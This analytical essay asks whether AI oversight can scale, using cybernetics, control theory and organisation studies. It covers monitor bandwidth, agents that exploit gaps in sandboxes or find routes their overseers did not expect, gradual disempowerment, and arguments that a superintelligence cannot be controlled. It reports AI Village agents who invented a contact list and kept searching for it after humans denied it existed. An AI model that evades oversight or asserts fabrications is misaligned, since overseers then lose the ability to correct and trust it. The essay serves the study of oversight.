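# Whether oversight that works at small scale can extend to institutions and civilisation

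## What it means for oversight to scale

Oversight means understanding what a system does and being able to correct it, either during the act or afterwards. At small scale this is ordinary work, such as an editor reading a translation or an auditor checking a ledger. The EU AI Act and the OECD's AI principles also rely on oversight, but there it may have to cover all of a company's AI systems or the market in which they operate. Researchers who study organisations have long asked whether the small-scale practice can extend that far. AI agents make the question practical in a new way, because they can act faster and in greater numbers than people can follow.

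### One engineer, one firm, one economy

A bounded interaction is a task with a known start, a known end and few enough possible actions for one person or team to check. An example is a software engineer working with a single AI coding agent, a program built on a language model that plans a task, edits files and runs commands by itself. The agent proposes a change to the code, called a "pull request", and the engineer reads it and either merges it or sends it back.

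Even a bounded oversight task can be hard. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that code review worked in the past because experienced engineers happened to read changes faster than junior colleagues wrote them. Agents now write changes faster than engineers can read them. *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026) reports that its author merged 170 changes in a peak seven-day period that November, nearly all of them to live software. An engineer who spent a forty-hour week only on reviewing them would have about fourteen minutes for each.

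With ten thousand agents, the same firm would have far more changes to review. *The Gaps Agent-Scale Engineering Just Exposed* (Lee, 2026) cites Anthropic's engineering account, which reports that the company's merged changes rose from roughly 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. At fourteen minutes each, reading 30,000 changes would take 7,000 hours a day, or the full working day of about 875 people. Firms in this position tend to change what they check. According to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), an OpenAI team that built ChatGPT's advertising product without human-written code relied on layers of tests and on sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can touch), and reviewed the changes in batches, with its engineers in effect managing agents.

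The last example is an economy of a thousand such firms, with ten million agents in total. Three things have grown since the example of the single engineer, and each causes different problems.

The number of actions has grown, and this is the easiest kind of growth to reason about because the work of checking grows in proportion. Twice as many changes need twice as many reviewers. The volume can still overwhelm people. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which reviewers keep approving actions but no longer scrutinise them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says the strain begins as early as when one human answers for one agent.

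The number of possible interactions between agents grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten thousand agents make about 50 million possible pairs, and ten million make about 50 trillion, so a thousandfold rise in agents brings a millionfold rise in pairs. Most pairs will never meet, but those that do can fail in ways that a check on either agent alone would miss. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. One agent invented a contact list of 93 people. Another created an empty file under the list's name, which is not the sort of action a reviewer would stop. Every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, while humans repeatedly told them that it did not exist.

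The same thing can happen between firms with no AI at all. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes two Amazon booksellers whose automatic repricing systems reacted to each other until one book was priced at more than 23 million dollars. Either seller might have checked its own pricing rule line by line and found nothing wrong. It is uncertain how common such failures will become among AI agents. Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026 and found that few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to one another, though agents were already interacting by accident in shared documents, calendars and codebases.

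The actors have also become more capable, and extra reviewers may not help with this. If nobody on the staff can tell whether a piece of work is right, hiring more people with the same skills won't change that. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor of AI review tools sponsored the survey, so the figure deserves some caution, and the low confidence may reflect the volume of code as much as its difficulty. In practice the three kinds of growth happen together, which is one reason people arguing about "scale" so often mean different things by it.

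### Oversight and control

Writers on AI use "oversight" and "control" almost interchangeably, but *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) tries to distinguish them. It defines control as operational work done before or during an act to prevent failure. Oversight either comes after the act or belongs to policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, repair them, or give people a reason to avoid the next one. For example, a sandbox that keeps an agent away from the customer database is control, while an audit of the agent's logs a month later is oversight.

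The distinction between oversight and control is less clear than those two examples suggest. Manheim and Homewood also recognise "active" oversight, in which a person watches the system in real time and can step in. They grant that this works only by triggering some control, so an alarm is of little use if nobody can stop the machine. They add that the distinction depends heavily on where one draws the boundary of the system. A quality inspector at the end of an automated production line can be described as overseeing the line from outside or as one component of a larger system that controls its own output, and management has to decide which description to adopt.

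Manheim and Homewood observe that every form of oversight depends on the ability to detect failures, and that some systems leave no room for a person to detect anything in time. Nobody supervises a car's fuel injection stroke by stroke, so engineers fix its limits in advance. Manheim and Homewood place AI-written changes to complex software in a similar class, but because they are hard to understand. Tests can check such changes, and formal proofs can sometimes guarantee them, but watching them in real time is of little use when even the system's own developers often do not understand what a change will do. As a system grows, effort will therefore probably shift from watching it to setting limits beforehand and reviewing it afterwards. That shift may be sensible, but a limit is only a form of control, and there is no oversight of it until someone checks that it holds.

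### Demand, capacity and the gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines three terms for describing whether oversight is falling behind. Oversight demand is how much oversight a process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to supply it, including expertise, labour and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight that people actually carry out. The paper developed these terms for AI companies that use AI to do their own research, but nothing in the definitions is specific to those companies.

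The gap is therefore demand minus the oversight actually performed, not demand minus capacity. Suppose, with invented figures, that 170 changes need a careful reading this week, and that the engineer has the time and skill to read 120 but reads only 60. The gap is 110 changes. The engineer lacked the capacity to read 50 of these, but could have read the other 60. A better review tool might increase the number of changes the engineer can read without increasing the number the engineer does read. Chan and colleagues note more generally that cost or negligence can lead an organisation to forgo oversight that it is able to perform.

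Two papers give reasons to expect this to happen often. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a model in which computing power and accumulated knowledge drive down the cost of automating a task, while scarce expertise and slow feedback drive up the cost of verifying the result. Firms in the model deploy the work unchecked, and hidden risks accumulate. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's main attraction is its autonomy, which close supervision reduces.

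Automation can widen or narrow the gap between the demand for oversight and the capacity to provide it. Chan and colleagues suggest that it might narrow because AI systems leave extensive logs, can be monitored continuously in ways human staff would not accept, and may come to make fewer errors than people do. But AI systems also produce more work to review, and a company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people who know its systems from the inside. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that extended use of AI also wears down the mental skills that oversight requires. If that is right, capacity shrinks as demand grows, and an overseer who looks adequate at the start of a deployment may no longer be adequate two years later.

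The framework's one weakness is that the amount of oversight needed depends on how much risk people will accept and what they will give up to avoid it, and people differ on both. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking changes in the demand for oversight and leaving its absolute level open. They also propose directly measuring the share of AI-produced work that turns out to have defects, grouped by how much oversight each piece received.

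### Who is in control, and at what level

Chin and colleagues use "control" more broadly than Manheim and Homewood do, to mean the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires goals that do not conflict and a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also requires what cyberneticians call requisite variety, roughly a range of responses wide enough to handle the disturbances that arise. Chin and colleagues then ask who is in control at each of three levels.

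In an individual, one mind runs the whole control loop. A coordinated group, such as a small firm or a nation-state, consists of individuals and smaller groups with their own goals, so keeping those goals aligned becomes a separate task. Humanity, the third level, differs from a group in kind as well as size because it has no defined seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop.

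Oversight differs at each level because it depends on who is outside the thing being overseen. Managers oversee engineers, while auditors, courts and regulators oversee firms. Legislatures and voters oversee the regulators, at least in a democracy. Oversight at institutional scale, which covers a whole organisation, market or state, can therefore usually rely on someone outside it. At civilisational scale, the object is the world system, and no one is outside it. Any correction has to come from parties within the system, who have a stake in the result and may depend on the arrangement that needs correcting.

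Correction is still possible. Chin and colleagues cite the ozone layer, where people detected the thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer has gradually recovered. But that problem had a measurable signal and few causes. They worry more about gradual disempowerment, a slow build-up of local and often rational decisions to delegate in which no single step looks like a loss of control.

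### Measuring size

Three quantities recur in arguments about scale. The first is the size of the state space, the set of all conditions a system could be in. If each agent is either running or stopped, every added agent doubles the number of possible joint conditions, so ten agents have 1,024.

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and ten bits are enough to pick out one condition from those 1,024. The difference between counting conditions and counting bits is easy to lose and worth keeping. With ten thousand agents, the number of conditions has more than three thousand digits, yet a full report of which agents are running at this moment still takes only ten thousand bits, less than a page of text. So the explosion of the state space defeats anyone who hopes to test every condition in advance. It does not by itself defeat someone who wants to know what is going on now. (Real agents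 have far more than two conditions each, which lengthens the report a great deal but leaves the logic alone.)

The scaling exponent describes how the resources needed for oversight grow with a system's size. If they grow as size to the power *b*, an exponent of 1 means that a system ten times larger needs ten times the oversight. Above 1, oversight takes up a growing share of the system as it gets larger, and below 1 a shrinking share. In *How much regulation do we need from genomes to society?*, Yang, Kempes and colleagues (2024) estimate an exponent of 1.28 for lawyers in American cities, so a city ten times larger has about nineteen times as many. They find an exponent of 0.91 for managers in Norwegian companies, so a company with ten times the staff has about eight times as many managers. These estimates are based on counts of people in each role, so they don't show whether the cities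 and companies have enough of them.

### Where the answers part

There are four main answers to whether oversight can scale. The first is that human capacity sets a hard limit, because a person can absorb only so much information in an hour and turn only so much of it into corrections. The second is that institutions get around this limit by using departments, rules and summaries, so that no one person has to see everything. The third is to use AI overseers, which would help weaker supervisors judge stronger systems and could be linked in chains that reach up to the strongest. The fourth is that oversight fails because those who could perform it lose the incentive or come to depend too heavily on what they are supposed to correct, rather than because they lack capacity.

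Evidence can bear on four points at which these answers part:

- Cost growth: if the cost of oversight rises faster than the size of the system, better structure postpones the limit without removing it.
- Loss along chains: hierarchies of officials and chains of AI overseers both pass judgements from link to link, and both are in difficulty if each link loses much accuracy.
- Survival outside trials: a mechanism may work in an experiment and decay once an institution with a budget and a deadline runs it, as the incentive account predicts.
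- Keeping up with AI now in use: if people are already failing to follow present systems, the remedies have less time to prove themselves than their advocates tend to assume.

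## The case that human capacity sets the limit

The oldest argument that oversight cannot scale comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. It does not depend on lazy overseers or badly designed institutions. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. The number of conditions a system can be in multiplies with every extra part.
2. An overseer's control bandwidth, the rate at which a person can take in information and turn it into corrections, stays the same however large the system becomes.
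3. To keep the system in an acceptable condition, the overseer needs enough different responses to match the different things that can go wrong.
4. Beyond some size, therefore, the overseer loses control.

Hardly anyone disputes the premise that conditions multiply. *Designing for perpetual control*, an essay about machines that modify themselves, adds that such a machine's possible histories branch with every change it could make to itself, so their number may be infinite. As for the other two premises, a theorem supports the need for matching responses, and psychologists and neuroscientists have measured human bandwidth.

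### A game with a table

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, used a game to derive the need for matching responses. One player, D, stands for the disturbances and picks a row in a table of letters. The other, R, stands for the regulator, meaning whoever or whatever makes the corrections. R sees the row, then picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column meet.

| | α | β | γ |
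|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

If R wants the outcome *a*, R can always get it with this table by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without column γ, R cannot produce *a* when D picks 3.

The general result holds if no outcome appears twice in the same column, meaning that the same response to two different disturbances always produces two different outcomes. Each outcome then appears at most once per column, so with *c* columns it can cover at most *c* rows. In a table with *r* rows, R is therefore left with at least *r*/*c* different outcomes, however well R plays.

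If there are 64 possible disturbances and the regulator R has 8 possible responses, R can at best narrow the outcomes to 8. If only one outcome is acceptable, R can reach it for at most 8 of the 64 disturbances, and would need 64 responses to reach it every time. Measured in bits, the disturbances have a variety of 6 and the responses a variety of 3, so the outcomes have a variety of at least 6 − 3 = 3. This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby summarised as "variety can destroy variety".

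No invention can overturn the law, because it follows from the possible arrangements of a table, not from experiment. But a real situation may not meet the condition on the columns. Ashby therefore gave a second version in which each outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, and the minimum number of outcomes falls to *r*/(*kc*). If each of the 8 responses deals equally well with 8 different disturbances, the minimum is 64/(8 × 8) = 1, and full control becomes possible. Restarting a crashed program is such a response, because it fixes many faults without the operator having to tell them apart.

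The law also applies to communication. A regulator can cancel disturbances no faster than it can receive and pass on information about them, so an overseer can be limited by either its incoming or its outgoing bandwidth. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers can deliver 576,000 bits a day between them, about 6% of what complete regulation would require. More incoming information would not be enough, because the general can dictate orders at only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day.

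### What one bit of observation buys

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a related result for physical systems. They measured uncertainty about a system's state as entropy, in bits, and compared a controller that acts blind with one that observes the system first. The entropy that the observing controller can remove obeys

ΔH(observing) ≤ ΔH(blind) + I,

where I is the number of bits that the controller learns about the state. Each bit observed therefore buys at most one bit of extra control.

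Their simplest example is a system that is in state 0 or state 1, with a controller that can either leave it alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, a controller that has not observed the state cannot reduce its uncertainty with either action. With one bit of observation, it can put the system in the desired state every time. But Touchette and Lloyd point out that the controller would not need this information if it could use an action that forces different states into the same one, such as "set to 0". An overseer who can restore a system from a trusted backup likewise needs to know very little about what went wrong, if losing the work since the backup is acceptable.

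Their other example is a chaotic system, in which small uncertainties grow. If uncertainty about the state grows by a factor of at least 2^λ at each step, whatever action the controller takes, the controller must observe at least λ bits per step to offset that growth. Below that rate, its uncertainty increases with every step.

### Ten bits a second

If control requires bits, the rate at which people can supply them matters. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister estimate that rate at about 10 bits a second. According to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate in fibroblasts*, they averaged over activities such as speaking, reading, typing, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube. They contrasted the result with the roughly one billion bits a second that the senses gather. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10-bit figure includes the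 choice of key when typing, because it changes the text, but excludes variations in a keystroke that leave the text the same.

At 10 bits a second, a person can absorb about 1.4 million bits in a forty-hour week. The ten-thousand-bit report on which of a firm's agents are running would take nearly 17 minutes to absorb. If the agents changed state unpredictably every minute, the report would be out of date long before its reader had finished.

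*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises a published comment in which Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the 10-bit limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think carries most of the information a person handles. This is a serious objection to 10 bits as a figure for the whole nervous system, but it matters less for oversight, since reading a proposed change or judging a loan decision is deliberate thought. It might matter more for a pilot or a crane operator.

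The number also depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates for speech of about 39 bits a second at the level of sounds and 13 at the level of words. Ashby's assumptions of 10 bits per word and 200 words a minute imply about 33 bits a second for reading. The true figure for oversight could easily be three or four times Zheng and Meister's. But even a fourfold gain would let an overseer keep up with only two doublings of the work, and Anthropic's merged changes grew twelvefold between May and September 2026.

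### From the law to AI

A thought experiment familiar among AI-safety researchers applies the law to a favourable case. A group of people oversees a very capable AI system that reports truthfully, notices every potential problem and asks for guidance whenever it is unsure. As the system grows, one of four things happens:

- The variety of its questions outruns the people, who lose control even though the system is trying to leave them in charge.
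- The people enhance their own minds and keep up.
- The number of important decisions per day stays roughly constant while everything else grows.
- The people need to convey only a finite description of what they want, after which they can stop monitoring.

Enhancement looks unpromising if the bottleneck is forming judgements. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* recounts Zheng and Meister's half-joking prediction that a person communicating through a brain implant with a vast number of channels would be about as fast as someone making a phone call. The finite description might be short, or it might contain as much data as a copy of a human brain. Proponents of the argument think it would be extremely lucky if the number of important decisions stayed constant. That seems too pessimistic, since organisations work hard to keep the number of decisions that reach the top roughly constant, and some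 succeed.

AI agents' greater speed makes the problem worse. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power, not grant it* compares a human in charge of such agents to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of a rapidly expanding company, so that the company's forty-hour week lasts 48 minutes for the executive.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, makes the strongest claim. He argues that in the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, complete control is impossible without sacrificing safety, and he concludes that "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both". One argument is a paradox: a fully obedient AI that is ordered to disobey violates the order whatever it does. Another uses Conant and Ashby's theorem that a regulator as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the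 system it regulates. Yampolskiy reasons that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model it. He adds that they could not restrict its output either, because it needs an almost unlimited range of responses to cope safely with the real world.

Yampolskiy also quotes a passage from Ashby that applies to much ordinary oversight. Some regulators get information about disturbances only from the errors they cause. The better such a regulator works, the fewer errors occur and the less information it gets, so it can never be perfect. An auditor who relies on incident reports has the same problem.

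These arguments show that perfect control is impossible, but that is also true of much smaller systems. Chin and colleagues observe that no system has enough variety to counter everything its environment could do, so nobody has absolute control over anything. Because this limit applies to a delivery company as much as to a superintelligence, it doesn't show at what size oversight fails. The theorem about models describes the best possible regulator, but an adequate one may be enough for an overseer. Yampolskiy himself accepts that people could trade some capability for some control and get a very beneficial system with limited risk.

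In *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?*, Ellen draws on the work of Landry, a systems theorist, to argue that machines need different surroundings from people. Machinery that could maintain and reproduce itself without human help would, over time, change the world to suit its own components. Ellen argues that any control mechanism could detect and correct only a tiny share of the effects. The argument is about machinery that no longer needs people, which does not describe the coding agents in a software firm. The small share of effects under control is also weaker evidence against control than it appears, because a helmsman can steer a ship with a tiny fraction of the forces acting on it.

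Atreides (2023) writes in *The Human Governance Problem* that "Humanity has already created systems too complex for humanity itself to manage." He thinks even a moderately sized city exceeds human cognitive bandwidth. When officials reach that point, they simplify and fall back on cognitive biases, and hiring consultants only passes the problem to people with the same limits. His examples include the 4,334-page United States tariff schedule and the Colorado River, from which south-western states have allocated themselves more water than flows through it.

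Neither example fits his thesis very well. An importer can look up one line of the tariff schedule, and nobody has to hold the rest in mind. Seeing that the river is over-allocated only requires comparing two numbers, 15 million acre-feet a year and a smaller average flow, which is well within anyone's bandwidth. The states have kept to the larger number for a century, more likely because of what each would lose by correcting it. Atreides' remedy is to build artificial general intelligence whose bandwidth can grow with the problem. He shares a premise with Yampolskiy, but it leads him to recommend something close to what Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control.

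### Size and variety

Ashby rejected the simple version of the argument in the same book that set out the law. In his chapter on very large systems, he wrote that "largeness in itself is not the source" of the difficulty. The main cause is usually the variety of the disturbances that the regulator has to act against. Size and variety tend to rise together, because each new part may start in an unknown condition and may let in disturbances of its own. When they don't, the difficulty depends only on the variety.

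In another of Ashby's exercises, a ship's bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second. That comes to about 6.3 bits a second, which experience shows is normally enough to steer a ship through wind, traffic and shoals. A large ship has many parts and a large crew, but the disturbances that call for a distinct order from the bridge fit within one person's bandwidth, even on Zheng and Meister's figure.

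A report on which of the ten thousand agents are running takes ten thousand bits only if every agent is as likely to be stopped as running. If each agent instead has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stopped, independently of the others, a well-designed report needs about 114 bits on average, which a person could absorb in around 11 seconds. The system is the same size, but the report can be shorter because the overseer already knows how often agents stop.

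Conversely, a system can handle an enormous volume and fail on variety. Chin and colleagues describe how Klarna, a payments company, replaced much of its customer-service workforce with an AI assistant that handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. It resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with a reported average of eleven for human staff. Service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, for which the assistant had too few good responses. The chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire staff.

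Size alone therefore does not imply loss of control. Ashby accepted that a regulator with a fixed channel faces an absolute limit on how much it can regulate, but he described four options for someone facing a system that seems too large.

One option is to lower the standard, so that more outcomes count as acceptable. Ashby called this somewhat trivial, but organisations do it all the time, often without saying so.

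Another is to enlarge the regulator. A thousand overseers have up to a thousand times the bandwidth of one, though they lose some of it whenever they have to inform each other. (A later refinement, the multi-scale law of requisite variety, requires enough variety at each level of organisation as well as in total.)

The overseer may also find a constraint, meaning a regularity that makes the real variety of the disturbances smaller than it looked. Ashby thought this was the only hope for a regulator whose capacity is fixed and whose other options are closed. He develops the example of repetition. A laboratory water bath may be disturbed by a cold draught, sunshine or the immersion of a cold object. There are 3 to the power 400 possible sequences of 400 such disturbances, a number with 191 digits. A device with three correct responses can still handle every sequence, because each kind of disturbance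 calls for the same response whenever it recurs.

Lastly, the overseer can build a machine that does the regulating. Ashby insisted that when one regulator builds another, the capacity of the first does not limit that of the second. A person who could never adjust a furnace every second for a year can build a thermostat that does.

Choosing the right machine also takes information, but perhaps surprisingly little. Ashby imagined searching for one particular atom among the 10 to the power 73 in the visible universe. Checking them one by one, even at a million a second, would be hopeless. Asking once a second which half of the remaining atoms contains the right one would find it in just over four minutes. This method requires some way of dividing the possibilities into groups. For a machine, that usually means being able to set each part correctly without regard to the others. Engineers can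 do this with a thermostat but not with the billions of numerical weights in a trained neural network, so it is uncertain how far people who oversee AI can rely on this kind of selection.

### Disturbances that grow

Control theory shows more exactly which parts of a system use up bandwidth. Around the turn of the century, control theorists proved the data-rate theorem for linear systems, whose behaviour can be broken down into separate patterns of movement called modes. Disturbances die away by themselves in stable modes but grow in unstable ones. To keep the system in bounds, a controller needs at least as many bits of information per step as the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the modes' growth factors per step, counting only the unstable modes.

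The reasoning resembles Touchette and Lloyd's chaotic example. If a mode doubles at each step, uncertainty about its position doubles too, and one bit of observation halves it again. Two such modes therefore require 2 bits per step (slightly more if there is any noise). Adding stable modes, even ten million of them, greatly increases the number of states but doesn't change the number of bits required.

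The size of the state space is thus a poor guide, on its own, to how much oversight a system needs. An overseer has to track the problems that get worse when left alone. In a software firm, a wording mistake in an internal memo usually doesn't spread, but a faulty assumption can if other agents copy it into their own work, as happened with the invented contact list in the AI Village.

The theorem assumes the controller knows the system's dynamics, including which modes are unstable. Overseers of AI agents often don't know this, and learning it uses bandwidth that the formula doesn't count. The number of unstable modes therefore sets a minimum bandwidth, and overseers probably need much more in practice.

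### Growth without structure

A stronger version of the capacity argument survives these objections, because growth can itself create unstable modes. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May considered a system of *n* parts, each of which returns to rest if it is disturbed on its own. Any two parts may affect each other, with a probability *C* that ecologists call the connectance. The effects are random in sign and have a typical strength σ, relative to how quickly a part returns to rest. For large systems, May found that the whole is almost certainly stable when

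σ√(*nC*) < 1

and almost certainly unstable when the left-hand side exceeds 1. With a strength of 0.1 and a connectance of 0.1, the threshold is 1/(0.1² × 0.1), or 1,000 parts. No individual part changes as the system passes this size, and the average connection is no stronger than before.

May's model and the data-rate theorem together show how much information an overseer needs to keep a system of a given size stable. The unit of time here is the period in which a part on its own sheds about two-thirds of a disturbance. A system with somewhat fewer than 1,000 parts has no unstable modes, so the overseer needs no information to keep it stable. At 2,000 parts, random matrix theory implies about 180 unstable modes, and the overseer needs about 44 bits per unit of time to stabilise them. At 4,000 parts, the overseer needs about 460 bits. For very large systems, the requirement grows roughly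 as the number of parts to the power 1.5, so a system ten times larger requires about thirty times the information.

Whether those 460 bits are too many depends on how fast the system runs. If the unit of time is a day, one person could absorb them in under a minute. If it is a second, the job would take at least 46 people, each absorbing 10 bits a second, dividing the work perfectly and never taking a break. Faster AI agents therefore make a system harder to oversee even when their number and connections stay the same.

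In May's formula, connectance matters as much as the number of parts. If connectance rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the threshold falls from 1,000 parts to 250. A firm that gives all its agents access to the same workspace could therefore cross the threshold without adding any agents.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that connections are random. Large ecosystems do persist, which is why ecologists treated May's result as a puzzle about how real ecosystems differ from random ones. Engineers and managers also choose which parts to connect. If they divide 10,000 parts into 20 separate blocks of 500, keeping the same strength and connectance within each block, every block falls below the threshold, and so does the whole system. Ashby had made a similar point by imagining a world in which every variable affected every other, so that turning a page might change the lights and alter the speed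 of the clock. He thought that regulation and organised life would be impossible in such a world. May's condition quantifies that intuition. It supports a limit on unstructured growth, but leaves open how much structure people can maintain as a system grows and what resources that takes, which are partly empirical questions.

### Actors who exploit the regularities

Defenders of the capacity argument can reasonably reply that a constraint helps the regulator only while it holds, and that some actors have the ability, and sometimes the motive, to break it.

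Suppose that in the game with the table, 8 of the 64 disturbances account for 99% of accidental disturbances, and the overseer has prepared the correct response to each of those 8. The overseer then fails against accidents at most 1% of the time. An adversary who knows which responses are prepared will pick one of the other 56 disturbances and succeed every time. The two cases differ only in how the disturbance is chosen. Ashby mentioned this situation briefly when he described several regulators competing inside one system, each pursuing its own goal, and he referred his readers to game theory.

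Even without hostile intent, an AI agent under pressure to finish a task may find a route that its overseers did not expect, because it can search through more routes than they can. Chin and colleagues add that social systems drift as norms and beliefs change, so a range of responses that is wide enough now may later become too narrow. An overseer who relies on a pattern in past behaviour may not notice when it ends.

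One response is to restrict what the agents can do, which keeps the variety of disturbances low. But Chin and colleagues argue that forcing a subordinate's actions into line with the goals of those above usually reduces the range of situations the subordinate can handle. A delivery company that allowed its drivers no discretion, for example, would cope badly with closed roads. Their point is a milder form of Yampolskiy's claim that nobody can limit a general intelligence without taking away what it needs. Chin and colleagues regard it as a balance that managers keep adjusting, which seems closer to how organisations work, though it doesn't guarantee that the balance will stay tolerable as subordinates become more capable than their managers.

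Constraints also differ in how easily an adversary can break them. Ashby contrasted the tortoise, whose shell blocks many kinds of blows without any information about them, with the fencer, who wears no armour and has to watch every move. A statistical regularity, such as "agents rarely touch the payroll files", protects an overseer only against actors who have no reason to touch them. If the agents' machine has no connection to the payroll system, their intentions matter much less. A capable agent may still find a gap in this barrier before its overseers do, so someone has to keep testing it. Testing also uses human bandwidth, but the amount grows with the number of openings in the barrier and the agents' ingenuity, and only indirectly with the number of actions they take.

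## The case that institutional structure gets round the limit

No government has ever watched everything its citizens do. Tax officials examine a small share of returns closely, and judges hear only the disputes that somebody brings to them. Large societies still enforce most of their laws most of the time. People who think oversight can scale start from this fact. They can accept Ashby's law and the low estimates of human bandwidth because they deny that anyone has to absorb everything a system does. In their view, a good institution keeps most actions within safe bounds without attention from the centre, and brings the exceptions to somebody who can deal with them.

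### Dividing the work

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, made the best-known argument for dividing a large task into parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches of 1,000 parts each and whose customers keep telephoning. Whenever a watchmaker answers the phone, the piece he is working on falls apart. Tempus assembles each watch in a single run, so he loses everything he has put together so far. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten larger units, so he loses only the unfinished unit.

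Simon set the chance of a call at 1 in 100 for each part added. Tempus then has a 0.99^1000 chance of finishing a watch he starts, or about 43 in a million, and adds some 2.3 million parts for every watch he finishes. Hora completes 111 units per watch, has a 0.99^10 chance of finishing each unit he starts, or about 90%, and adds roughly 1,170 parts. Tempus therefore takes about 2,000 times as long. Simon's estimate was 4,000, because he counted only about five parts for each of Hora's attempts, the number an interruption destroys, although most attempts succeed and use all ten. If the watches had 10,000 parts, Hora would need ten times as long as before, while the number of parts Tempus would have to add for each finished watch would have 46 digits.

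An organisation that reviews and signs off its work in small pieces is like Hora, the watchmaker in Herbert Simon's parable who builds watches from stable subassemblies. A fault spoils only one piece, and the amount of reviewing grows only in proportion to the work. But this depends on each piece staying sound after approval, whatever happens to the others.

Simon calls systems in which this is roughly true "nearly decomposable". Interactions within each part are strong, and those between parts are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the temperatures start out uneven, each room settles to a single temperature within hours, almost regardless of the other rooms. Differences between rooms take days to even out, and during that time only each room's average matters to the rest. Once each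 room has settled, a building with 100 rooms of 20 cubicles needs 100 thermometers instead of 2,000.

Near-decomposability thus justifies coarse-graining, which means describing a system by a few summary quantities. A head office can work from divisional totals for the same reason a caretaker can work from one thermometer per room.

Simon conceded that very few conceivable systems have this property, but he thought it common in nature and prominent in organisations, where most people deal with a limited number of colleagues. He also noted an exception in the economy, since household consumption has strong links to most industries. *Complex systems* (2011), a commentary on Simon, points to labour unions and corporate lobbies, which affect government without being part of it. A business lobby may influence both a government's policy and a healthcare company's strategy, so someone who checked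 each government department separately could miss the lobby's role.

AI agents weaken the separation between departments in a way Simon had no reason to consider. Two departments that have nothing to do with each other may still run their agents on the same underlying model. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI agents, cites reviews of large deployments which found that the failures of seemingly independent agents are correlated when they share a model. Shared memory and tools create further links. A firm can still separate its agents, as in the example of 10,000 parts split into stable blocks of 500, but it may have to separate their models and memories as well as their tasks.

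The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a deeper objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. In some systems, parts affect one another in ways that operators neither expect nor see at the time. Perrow called this interactive complexity. Some systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that a disturbance passes quickly from part to part with little slack to absorb it. Interactive complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, but tight coupling leaves no time for that and requires central command and rehearsed responses. Perrow thought no organisation could do both well, so a system with both properties would have accidents from time to time however carefully people ran it.

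Another of Simon's examples helps explain why interactive complexity is so damaging. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a thief who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs about 500. Operators of an interactively complex plant get no such signal, because they can't tell whether one component is in the right state until they know the state of the others.

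The usual reply to Perrow is that people can often choose how tightly to couple a system. Stock exchanges suspend trading after a sharp fall in prices, and a software firm could make every change wait an hour before other agents build on it. This seems right, but delay reduces the speed that the firm wanted from agents. Telukunta and colleagues describe a related paradox: as a company gets better at deploying agents automatically, the interactions among them multiply faster than it can extend its oversight.

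### Matching scale to scale

Dividing up oversight doesn't settle which decisions belong at which level. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) approaches this question by applying Ashby's law separately at each scale, where scale is the number of components that act together. An army of ants has great variety in total, but it can't move a large object unless many ants pull the same way.

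They treat a system as a set of components and pair each component with the conditions that require a distinct response from it. The system "matches" its environment if no component ever gives the same response to two conditions that need different ones. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove that a matching system satisfies

C(system, *n*) ≥ C(environment, *n*)

at every scale *n*. Here C is complexity in bits, and C at scale *n* is roughly the amount of information in behaviour that at least *n* components share.

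In their example, government can fail in two ways that have little to do with how clever the officials are. If each town's schools have their own needs, a national education ministry that sets one policy for all of them lacks variety at the scale of a single town. If every town sets its own policy on international trade, the country lacks coordination at the scale where trade happens.

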